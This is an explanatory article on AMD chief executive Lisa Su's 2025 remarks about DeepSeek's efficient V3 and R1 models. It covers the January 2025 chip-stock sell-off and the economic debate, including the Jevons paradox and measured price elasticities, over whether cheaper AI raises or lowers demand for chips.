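# Lisa Su on DeepSeek and whether more efficient AI models reduce demand for chips

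## What DeepSeek built and why chip shares fell in January 2025

Lisa Su is the chair and chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a California company that designs processors for personal computers, servers and AI data centers. In AI chips, AMD is a distant second to Nvidia. *AMD shares dive as AI chip revenue disappoints investors* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in early 2025 at nearly 80 percent. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) put it as high as 98 percent, excluding chips that cloud companies design for themselves. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, China, released a model that rivaled the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Chip shares fell steeply a week later. Su argued repeatedly that year that cheaper AI would be used more widely and that the industry would need more computing in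 total. Whether she was right depends partly on what DeepSeek had made cheaper, and by how much.

### Training, inference and GPUs

A large language model is a network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch so that the network predicts the next token better. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce an answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, do this well and became the main type of AI chip. People in the field use "compute"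 to mean both this processing and the chips that do it.

A developer pays to train each model once, while the cost of inference grows with use. Up to 2024, the case for buying ever more GPUs relied heavily on training. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as their size, data and compute grow. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, describes scale as the accepted route to more capable models. Deming Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois who directs a center named for AMD, said in *Why DeepSeek could be good news for energy consumption* (Laws, 2025) that companies were buying as many GPUs as they could to train the next generation of models, and that this had driven up the shares of Nvidia and AMD. Elon Musk's company xAI had put 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into one cluster. Forecasts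 of chip sales therefore depended largely on how big the next models were expected to be.

### How V3 and R1 saved compute

DeepSeek's controlling shareholder is Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to DeepSeek's release list (2025), the lab introduced V3, a general-purpose model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It published the parameters of both, so anyone with enough hardware could run them. DeepSeek has since released other models, including V4, which keeps V3's basic mixture-of-experts scheme, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

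That scheme accounts for the largest saving. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that most layers of the network contain many small sub-networks, called experts. When a token reaches such a layer, the model scores how well it matches each expert, sends it to the eight best matches and to one shared expert that processes every token, and combines the results. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designers addressed this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which somewhat reduced the model's quality. DeepSeek's engineers mostly avoided the penalty by slightly lowering an expert's score when it has too much work and raising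 it when it has too little.

Zhao and colleagues put the training compute for V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. V3 needs only a little over a third less compute than Qwen2.5-72B, a smaller dense model from Alibaba. These reductions are in arithmetic, not storage, since all 671 billion parameters must stay in memory in case the next token needs them.

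Another technique reduces V3's memory use. To continue a text, a model reads stored data about every earlier token, and in long conversations this data can fill a GPU's memory and slow the GPU down. V3 stores a compressed version, a short list of numbers per token, and reconstructs the data it needs from that. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, which leaves room on the same chips to serve more users at once.

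DeepSeek also trained V3 largely in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This halves the memory needed for those numbers and in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. The danger is rounding error, because numbers grouped together share a scale, and one unusually large value can make that scale too coarse for the rest. The engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with American export controls. The slower links were a problem because a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data between chips, so the engineers wrote their own scheduling software to let the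 chips calculate while the data travel.

R1 added reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual way to teach a model to reason had been to show it many worked solutions, which people had to write. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers skipped that stage. As they describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they took the V3 base model, gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and sampled 16 attempts at each. A simple program scored every attempt for correctness and format. The training signal for an attempt with score r was its advantage over the rest of its group:

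advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Comparing attempts with one another uses fewer resources than the standard method. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the researchers went back to using some worked examples and alternated them with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent, about level with the 79.2 percent of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

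As R1-Zero improved during this training, its answers grew longer, with hundreds to thousands of tokens of intermediate steps. R1 also uses many tokens per answer, which partly offsets its low price per token.

### The training cost and what it covers

Newspapers reported that DeepSeek's V3 model cost "less than $6 million" to train. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplies the hours of GPU time by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek gave no such figure for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. That figure was US$294,000, which CTV News called the lab's first estimate of R1's training cost (*China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*).

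| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

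Since R1 was built from V3, its total computing cost by this method is the sum of the two, about $5.87 million. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compares DeepSeek's figures with the Stanford AI Index's training cost estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

DeepSeek's engineers state that their V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. That is a large exclusion, because they had worked out both the mixture of experts and the compressed memory on a previous model, V2. The figure also leaves out salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for eight weeks, whereas a lab repeating the work would first need a cluster of 2,048 GPUs and people who know how to use it. A subtler omission is the training of the R1-series model whose output was used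 in V3's final tuning, since the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for that tuning would hardly have covered it.

Many AI researchers doubted the numbers. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred it from buying. Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered the H800s for the R1 training run before export restrictions covered them, as The Decoder reported in *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Outside estimates of V3's cost still ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. Chen sided with DeepSeek, arguing that the lab had little to gain from lying because it had published its model and a detailed paper.

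The GPU-hours are at least arithmetically plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have to average about 386 trillion operations per second, around a fifth of the H800's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which a well-run cluster can achieve. So the gap between $6 million and several hundred million probably has less to do with false reporting than with the lower figure covering one successful training run and the higher one covering the cost of becoming a lab that can carry one out. Even if Wang was right about the 50,000 chips, they would bear only on the cost of building the lab. That cost matters more to an investor estimating future chip orders, and the $5.576 million figure excludes it.

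### The sell-off of 27 January 2025

Investors sold chip shares on Monday 27 January, a month after DeepSeek released V3 and a week after it released R1. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded on Apple's American app store. Nvidia's shares fell just under 17 percent. The company lost $593 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in Wall Street history, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was $279 billion. Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, lost $200 billion, according to NBC DFW in *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The main index of American chip shares dropped 9.2 percent, its worst day since March 2020.

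AMD fell 6.4 percent, as Wealth Professional reported in *Nasdaq and S&P 500 tumble as AI concerns shake tech stocks*. The Amazon and Meta figures below come from Taboga, and the others come from Carew and colleagues.

| Company | Role in AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Power and cooling equipment for data centers | −29.9% |
| Marvell | Custom and networking chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Custom and networking chips | −17.4% |
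| Nvidia | GPUs | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Data centers | −13.8% |
| AMD | GPUs and server processors | −6.4% |
| Alphabet | Buys chips and designs its own | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Buys chips and designs its own | +0.2% |
| Meta | Buys chips | +1.9% |

Losses were heaviest among companies that sell computing equipment, while the companies that buy it, such as Meta and Microsoft, fared much better. If investors had simply concluded that American AI was losing to China, Meta and Microsoft should have suffered too. Taboga reads the pattern as a reaction to news about the demand for compute, though he warns that other companies were reporting earnings in the same days and does not try to isolate DeepSeek's effect.

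AMD's milder fall is consistent with its smaller stake in AI, but one day's prices cannot establish the cause. In *Is Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) the Biggest Winner From Monday's Bloodbath?*, Duprey (2025) argued that AMD could benefit, because if a lab could build a leading model on second-rate chips, customers would not need to pay for Nvidia's best. But DeepSeek's chips were also made by Nvidia, and its engineers had tuned their software to them at a very low level, so its success was little evidence of how well AMD's chips would have done.

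DeepSeek's low prices gave investors another reason to sell chip shares. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek might have been charging less than R1 cost to run, but the model's parameters were public, so any company with GPUs could offer it, and competition would push its price toward the cost of running it.

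The AI industry's need for compute is the number of models it trains times the compute per model, plus the number of tokens it generates times the compute per token. DeepSeek seemed to have cut the compute per model and per token by something like a factor of ten, and it had published its methods, so its rivals could do the same. Investors reasoned that the industry would need about a tenth of the chips if companies kept training as many models of the same quality and customers kept using them as much as before. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said more cautiously that if DeepSeek's advance was real, it could mean "less demand for chips", fewer large data centers and less new power generation. Investors also had reason to sell even if they didn't believe in a tenfold drop. Nvidia traded at 56 times its yearly earnings because investors expected years of rapid growth,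 and a modest cut to that expected growth was enough to bring the price down.

The prediction that more efficient models would reduce demand for chips rests on a weak assumption, that everything else stays the same. AI labs had never aimed for a fixed level of quality, and a lab that learns to train today's model with a tenth of the compute can use the rest to train a better one. Reasoning models also use more tokens for each answer, and Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek expected them to place ever-increasing demands on computing resources. The number of requests can grow too, which was the main point of Su's reply and is central to what economists call the Jevons paradox. If each token takes a tenth of the compute, total compute for inference falls only if the number of tokens grows less than tenfold.

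## What Su said about DeepSeek during 2025

### The earnings call of 4 February

AMD held its quarterly call with financial analysts on 4 February 2025, eight days after the sell-off. Su mentioned DeepSeek in her prepared remarks and again when answering an analyst. The quotations from the call come from *超微半導體 (AMD) 2024 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript on the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog.

In the prepared remarks, Su mentioned DeepSeek together with the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle that publishes its models, and Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build AI data centers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD's data center revenue comes up short, leaving investors dismayed* (2025) put the planned investment in Stargate at $500 billion. Su said that "all of these initiatives require massive amounts of new compute" and that they would create growth for AMD. This is clear for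 Stargate, whose purpose is to buy and install compute, but much less obvious for DeepSeek, which had become famous for needing so little compute.

Vivek Arya, who covers chipmakers for Bank of America, later asked whether the DeepSeek news should make investors "more confident or more conservative" about the chip business. He also asked whether DeepSeek had done something disruptive enough to shrink the whole market.

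Su first said it was "a good thing" that developers could train and run models with less infrastructure, because it allowed the industry to keep deploying AI compute and to reach more applications and users. She then praised open source and called the pace at which people were adopting open-source models "pretty amazing". (DeepSeek's models are more precisely "open-weight", since the lab published their parameters but not their training data.) Su didn't explain why openness speeds adoption, but one likely reason is price competition among the companies that host the models. On Arya's main question, she said that AMD felt "bullish about the overall cycle". She pointed to Stargate again and said that AI was on a very steep part of its curve.

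Su said that cheaper AI would spread further and that AMD remained optimistic, but she did not explain why wider adoption should outweigh the saving on each task. If compute per token fell tenfold and use rose fivefold, the industry would need only half as much compute for inference. Arya had asked about this possibility, and Su did not estimate either the saving or the growth in use. She also did not mention the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it, although her argument holds only if something similar happens with AI.

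Stargate was weak support for Su's position. President Trump announced it on 21 January, a day after DeepSeek released R1 and before the sell-off, so it could not show how chip buyers had responded to DeepSeek. Su's remark just before the DeepSeek question was slightly more telling. She repeated AMD's forecast from the year before that the market for data center AI chips would reach $500 billion a year by 2028, and did not lower it. This made her position clear, but she gave no new calculation to support the figure.

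### GPUs and ASICs

Arya also asked whether DeepSeek had changed Su's view of how GPUs and ASICs would divide the market. An ASIC is a chip designed for a narrow set of tasks, such as running one company's models. Because it leaves out whatever those tasks don't need, it can do them more cheaply and with less power than a GPU. But its designers must decide what to leave out well before the chip enters service.

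Su argued that AI algorithms were still changing too much for application-specific chips (ASICs) to pay off in most cases. Programmers can adapt a GPU to a new algorithm, so she expected ASICs to remain "the smaller part" of the market. She did not cite DeepSeek here, but its V3 model illustrates her point. DeepSeek's engineers had changed the number format, how the model stores earlier tokens and how it divides work among experts. A chip built around dense models and 16-bit arithmetic could not have delivered most of the savings from those changes.

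The argument gets weaker as AI use grows. A company that answers billions of similar requests a day can afford to design a chip for them even if the chip is out of date in a few years, and the low prices that Su welcomed help create that demand. Microsoft and Meta, both important AMD customers, were already putting more resources into their own chips, according to the Cyprus Mail. Su hedged, saying that AMD was discussing ASIC projects with several customers and could supply the building blocks for them. When Blayne Curtis of the bank Jefferies raised the subject again, Su said she hadn't seen a big shift in what customers were asking for.

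Even if Su was right about ASICs, her reasoning favors GPUs in general, and Nvidia sold most of those.

### How AMD's shares reacted

AMD's shares gained just over 4 percent in regular trading before the call. They fell more than 8 percent after it, SiliconANGLE reported, and stood at $108.78 before the market opened on 5 February, down 9 percent. At that price, the company would lose about $17.5 billion of market value. By midday on 6 February the shares were at about $107, according to Fierce Sensors' *AMD posts record Q4, but can't beat back the AI malaise*, roughly a tenth below their level before the call. At least five analysts cut their price targets. Arya's bank lowered its target from $155 to $135, according to Meyer (2025), *AMD shares drop as data-center sales disappoint Wall Street*.

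AMD had given investors reasons to sell that were unrelated to DeepSeek. Its data-center revenue for the quarter, which combines server processors and AI GPUs, was $3.86 billion, up 69 percent from a year earlier but below the $4.14 billion analysts had expected. The outlook was worse, as Su said that data-center sales in the first half of 2025 would be about level with the second half of 2024, for both server processors and GPUs. That was a sharp change for a segment whose annual revenue had just grown by 94 percent. She also declined to forecast AI GPU revenue for 2025, although she had given such forecasts throughout 2024.

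Su attributed the pause to a change of products. AMD's next GPUs, the MI350 series, were due in mid-year, earlier than planned, and she expected them to lift sales in the second half. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research suggested that GPU sales might fall for two quarters in a row. Su rejected this and called the half-year comparison "roughly flattish, plus or minus".

DeepSeek may have made investors' reaction worse. Susannah Streeter of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown told reporters that investors "were always going to be more sensitive" after its arrival. But investors had already pushed AMD's shares down over DeepSeek on 27 January. On 4 February they learned of the revenue miss, the flat outlook and Su's views on DeepSeek within a couple of hours, so the share price alone isn't enough to separate the effects.

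Investors could also have accepted Su's argument about the industry and still sold AMD stock. Ben Barringer, an analyst at Quilter Cheviot, said the company was "struggling to catch up" in GPUs. That concern is about AMD's share of the market, so growth in the overall market would not resolve it.

### AMD's interest in DeepSeek's models

Besides needing to calm investors, Su had a commercial reason to like DeepSeek. Part of Nvidia's lead comes from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips and generally find easier than alternatives such as AMD's ROCm. When a lab keeps its model private, AMD has to persuade that lab to use its chips. With an open-weight model, AMD's engineers can adapt ROCm themselves and offer the result to anyone who wants to run it.

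On the February call, Su said that AMD's ROCm software had supported DeepSeek's V3 from "day zero" through SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Fierce Sensors noted that both AMD and Nvidia moved quickly to show how well DeepSeek's R1 ran on their products. AMD advertised its speed on R1 in its May results release. At a product event in June, Su said that AMD's new MI355 chip produced up to 30 percent more tokens per second than Nvidia's B200 when running R1 or Meta's Llama 3.1. These are AMD's own measurements, but they show how useful DeepSeek had become to the company as a public benchmark.

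DeepSeek's design also suits AMD's hardware. V3 reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory needed to store its parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. The MI355 has 288 gigabytes of memory, which by AMD's count is 1.6 times as much as the competing chip. Storing the parameters would therefore take three MI355s or four of the competing chips.

In March, Su spoke about DeepSeek with Tony Yu of the computer maker ASUS, in a conversation posted on the Chinese video site Bilibili. Benzinga's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says Silicon Scaling Getting 'More Difficult'* quotes her as calling DeepSeek popular around the world and its model "very innovative". She said DeepSeek had "surprised the world" by achieving something so sophisticated with limited computing resources. She also said that other developers were already adopting many of its techniques and that it had "inspired an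 even faster pace of innovation than before".

This praise for the engineering did not settle the question of chip demand. If other developers adopt DeepSeek's techniques, they save compute too, which is what investors had feared in January.

Su also told Yu that people could use their gaming PCs to run AI, which she called "a huge opportunity". AMD can gain from efficiency outside data centers because a model small enough to run on a PC gives people a reason to buy a better PC. Its PC processors brought in $2.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024. However, data centers no longer have to do any work that moves to PCs, so AMD could lose some demand there.

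### DeepSeek and export controls

DeepSeek built its models despite American limits on chip sales to China, so people cited it as evidence in the dispute over those limits. In an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, published on 1 May, Su argued that constraints encourage invention and that restrictions slow progress but don't stop it. She also said that followers need fewer resources than leaders.

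The remark about followers also bears on chip demand. If DeepSeek's models were cheap partly because other labs had already found out what works, the leading labs still have to pay for such research, and DeepSeek's costs don't show how much they will spend. This is a better argument for continued demand in training than anything Su said in February. But demand could also fall, because if followers can catch up cheaply, a lab earns less from being first, and its investors may become less willing to pay for the largest clusters.

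AMD had money at stake in the dispute. Tom's Hardware's *After projecting losses of $1.5 billion, AMD CEO Lisa Su calls for a balance between export controls and national security* judged that AMD had less to lose than Nvidia from a ban on sales to China, because it was a much smaller supplier of AI chips. Axios' *"Massive ten-year" AI boom is just starting, AMD CEO says* (2025) reported that by September both companies had agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from advanced chip sales to China.

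At the event Axios covered, Su spoke immediately after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and disagreed with his view that the United States should ban chip exports to China. She accepted controls on AMD's most advanced chips but saw exporting the others as an opportunity to spread AI systems built on American technology.

DeepSeek's history partly supports both of them. The controls on faster chips did not stop its engineers, but the engineers relied on thousands of Nvidia's H800s, which a stricter ban from the start would have denied them.

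### The argument from inference

On 12 June, at AMD's Advancing AI event, Su explained more fully why she expected demand to rise. According to the transcript published by AMD (2025), she said that training would always be the foundation, but that more capable models and new uses had greatly increased demand for inference. She listed DeepSeek among the makers of open models and expected companies to build hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions, of models specialized for particular tasks and industries. She said reasoning and other complex work would need "significantly more compute, which, frankly, is great for all of us".

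Su particularly emphasized agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. An agent can run all day, look up data and use other software. She compared the effect to adding "billions of new virtual users" to the world's computers.

These points fill in much of what was missing from her answer to Arya. Agents and specialized models increase the number of requests, and reasoning increases the number of tokens in each answer. Together, these increases could plausibly more than offset a large fall in the compute needed per token.

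AMD can also gain from agents without beating Nvidia. Much of what an agent does, such as searching a database or running a program, happens on ordinary server processors. AMD was much stronger in server processors than in GPUs, with what Su called a record 40 percent of the market.

Su forecast that inference would grow by more than 80 percent a year for the next few years, but she did not specify whether she meant tokens, compute or spending. If tokens grow by 80 percent a year, it takes almost four years to offset a single tenfold cut in compute per token, since 1.8⁴ is about 10.5. If compute grows by 80 percent a year, the forecast already accounts for any savings, but it assumes that demand for compute will keep growing, which investors doubted. Fierce Sensors' *AMD's Su sees inference driving grand TAM* reported the figure as part of her case that the AI chip market would exceed $500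 billion in 2028, which suggests that she meant compute or spending.

Su presented this as a long-held view, telling the June audience that "we always believed" inference would drive AI. She said much the same in an interview with WIRED that year, according to HotHardware's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su Discusses NVIDIA Rivalry, AI Strategy And More*. AMD's earlier business fits the claim. Its AI chips had unusually large memories, which help with inference, and by late 2024 Meta was using only AMD's MI300X to serve its largest Llama model on its own AI site. This made AMD less vulnerable to cheaper training than a company whose sales depended on ever larger training clusters. But DeepSeek had also made inference cheaper, and AMD's early bet on inference would protect it from that only if people used much more inference.

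AMD's sales pitch relied on the same assumption. Su said in June that the MI355 could deliver up to 40 percent more tokens per dollar than competing chips. A customer who wanted a fixed number of tokens could therefore spend up to 29 percent less. Chipmakers still improve their products every year because they expect customers to buy more tokens instead of spending less.

That precedent is encouraging for Su's view but not quite the same, because customers have to buy new chips to benefit from better hardware, whereas a more efficient model or program also speeds up the chips they already own. Su gave an example in February, when she said the MI300X had become 2.7 times as fast at inference since its launch, largely because of better software. AMD sold no extra chips to provide that capacity, and its customers had no reason to order more until their use grew enough to fill it.

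## The economic argument and the replies of other chip leaders

### Jevons, coal and Nadella's post

Su's February answer did not explain why the use of AI should grow faster than the compute per task falls. Economists have argued about this kind of question since the nineteenth century, when it was about coal.

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country would run out of coal. Optimists replied that steam engines were becoming more efficient and would need less of it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using fuel more economically instead increases consumption. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote of the optimists' assumption, in a passage that the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) reprints.

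*Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, an April 2025 Digitopoly column, distinguishes two claims that Jevons made. The first is that a more efficient engine makes power cheaper, so factories find more uses for it and burn some of the coal they had saved. Economists call this a rebound effect. The second is that the new uses could multiply until the country burned more coal than before, and only this larger rebound is the Jevons paradox. British coal consumption did rise as engines improved.

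Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, applied the idea to AI on 27 January 2025, the day of the sell-off. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on LinkedIn, as Fortune (2025) reported. He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Use could rise without fully offsetting the efficiency gain, but by invoking the Jevons paradox he implied that the industry would end up needing more GPUs. The economist Nouriel Roubini explicitly predicted that cheaper AI would "massively increase demand for AI compute", according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025), and energy analysts at Morgan Stanley saw "multiple indications" that the paradox applied.

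In March 2026 Mario Morales, AMD's head of corporate strategy, also cited the Jevons paradox by name at the trade show SEMICON China. Chen (2026), in *Semicon China 2026*, reports that Morales said model costs were falling roughly tenfold a year and expected usage to keep rising. If the whole fall came from lower compute per task, usage would have to grow more than tenfold every year to raise total compute.

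### When efficiency raises total compute

Let *c* be the compute that one task takes, such as answering a question or fixing a bug, and suppose that competition keeps the price of a task proportional to *c*. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Then

tasks demanded = *A* × *c*⁻ᵉ

where *A* stands for everything besides price that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many people have learned to use them. Multiplying by the compute per task gives

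total compute = *c* × *A* × *c*⁻ᵉ = *A* × *c*¹⁻ᵉ

When *c* falls, total compute falls if *e* is below one and rises, as in the Jevons paradox, if *e* is above one. The table shows the result if *A* stays the same and efficiency improves tenfold, about the gain investors inferred from DeepSeek's models. The last column shows how much *A* would have to grow to make up any shortfall.

| Elasticity *e* | Number of tasks | Total compute | Growth in *A* needed to keep compute level |
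|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | none |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | none |

*A* has grown as models have improved. A model that can fix a bug unattended gets work that nobody would have given to an older model at any price. Even with an elasticity of only 0.5, total compute rises after a tenfold saving if *A* grows more than 3.2 times. In that case the saving has still reduced demand for compute, which would have grown more without it. So an increase in chip sales after DeepSeek doesn't by itself prove the Jevons paradox.

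The two causes are easy to confuse, as figures from the consulting firm Bain show. According to Fortune (2026), Bain's analysts found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450 percent, to 5.5 times the earlier level. If price explained all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But the same figures fit an elasticity of 0.5 if *A* grew to about 3.9 times its earlier level. Bain's analysts attribute the growth to companies' upgrades to newer models and the longer queries that agents produce, which are largely changes in *A*.

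Efficiency can itself raise *A*, which supports Su's argument. The research organization Epoch AI calls one way this happens the performance effect. DeepSeek's compressed memory and its method of balancing work among experts should improve very large models as well as small ones. A lab that adopts them gets a better model from a given training run, so it has more reason to pay for a large run. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, differs because it mostly helps developers who are behind catch up.

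The formula also makes the paradox look more likely than it is, because it treats compute as the whole cost of a task. An employee may also have to set up the task and check the answer. If compute is half of the total cost, a one percent saving in compute lowers the total by only half a percent, so the elasticity has to exceed two before total compute rises. Sellers may also keep part of the saving as profit, which leaves customers less reason to use more.

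### Measured price elasticities

Most of the evidence on elasticity comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Better models both cost more and attract more use, so simply comparing prices and usage makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. Because this compares cheap models with expensive ones of different quality, it is weak evidence about what customers would do if a model they already liked became cheaper.

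Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by looking at open-weight models, which several companies host at different prices. Each model is the same whoever hosts it, so differences in model quality don't affect the comparison. They used 32,539 daily observations of tokens and prices, and controlled for speed, delay and the length of text each host accepts. Without controlling for the model, they found an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity, is 1.11, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

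An elasticity of 1.11 would just satisfy the condition for the paradox, but it applies to a single host. A host that cuts its price takes customers from others offering the identical model, and those tokens are not new demand. Some of the response isn't a customer's decision, since OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the paradox is unlikely to hold in the short run. They leave the long run open. A company may need a year to decide how to use AI, and data on day-to-day price changes can't capture that.

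In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper at New York University, Lisk (2026) estimated an elasticity of 0.78 with a different method. Individual models' list prices hardly moved between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products by maker and tier. To separate the effect of price from that of popularity, he used the number and quality of competing products to predict prices. The result depends on an assumption about how many potential customers are outside OpenRouter's data. The elasticity is 0.78 if total demand is twice the observed traffic and 1.10 if it is one and a half times, which puts the two estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

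In Lisk's data, weekly traffic tripled over those six months, from 3.2 to 9.9 trillion tokens, while list prices were nearly fixed, so cheaper tokens can hardly explain most of the growth. New models and OpenRouter's own growing popularity are likelier causes, and both belong in *A*. But whether growth belongs in *A* or counts as a response to price depends on how one measures price. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025 because they moved to better models. Someone who measures price per unit of quality would count much of this growth as a response to cheaper AI.

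A sale in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI discounted two new models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter. For most of that time, the discount was 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily token use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, so customers spent about 2.2 and 1.4 times as much on them. Use of a third model, Sol, which was released the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, grew by only 11 percent.

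This is strong evidence that developers react to prices, but weaker evidence about the whole market, because about three quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other labs. Daily use of Terra and Luna also averaged 38 percent more in the six days after the sale than during it, even though their prices had risen again. Something besides price was clearly increasing demand for these models, which were less than three weeks old when the sale began.

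Research on cloud computing has found similar results. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, but they also cite newer estimates of about 0.5 and 0.63 to 0.94. These estimates are for rented computers in general, and AI may differ. The estimate most favorable to the paradox, 1.42 in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), comes from a simulation in which developers who pay less per token build systems that use more tokens for each job. That mechanism is plausible, but the number reflects the model's assumptions rather than customers' behavior.

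Taken at face value, an elasticity of 0.78 means a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut total compute by 40 percent, while 1.11 means it would raise total compute by about 30 percent. The measurements lean toward the lower end for the market as a whole over weeks or months. They support Su's claim that cheaper AI gets used more, but her claim about total compute depends on responses to price that take longer to appear, or on growth in *A*.

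### How other chip leaders replied

Pat Gelsinger, who had left as Intel's chief executive in December 2024, argued in a post on the day of the sell-off that making computing much cheaper would expand its market. He compared computing to a gas, which expands to fill its container. Christophe Fouquet of ASML made a similar argument two days later, when the company reported its results. He expected lower costs to bring AI into more applications and so increase demand for chips.

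Su made the same argument in February, and it had the same gap. However, Fouquet's company, ASML, is better protected than AMD if demand shifts between types of chip. The Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips, and manufacturers need them for GPUs, ASICs and phone processors. AMD benefits only if customers choose its designs.

Nvidia focused more on the compute used for each answer. In a statement on 27 January, it praised DeepSeek's work as an example of "test-time scaling", in which a model does more computing while it answers, and pointed out that inference takes large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on the company's earnings call in February that reasoning models could use a hundred times as much compute.

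Huang's argument doesn't require a high price elasticity. If reasoning multiplies the compute for an answer by a hundred and better methods save nine tenths of it, the answer still takes ten times as much as before, even if nobody asks more questions. But the average increase would be smaller, because many questions don't need long reasoning and customers who pay by the token have a reason to avoid it when a short answer will do. Labs can also train models to reach the same answer in fewer steps.

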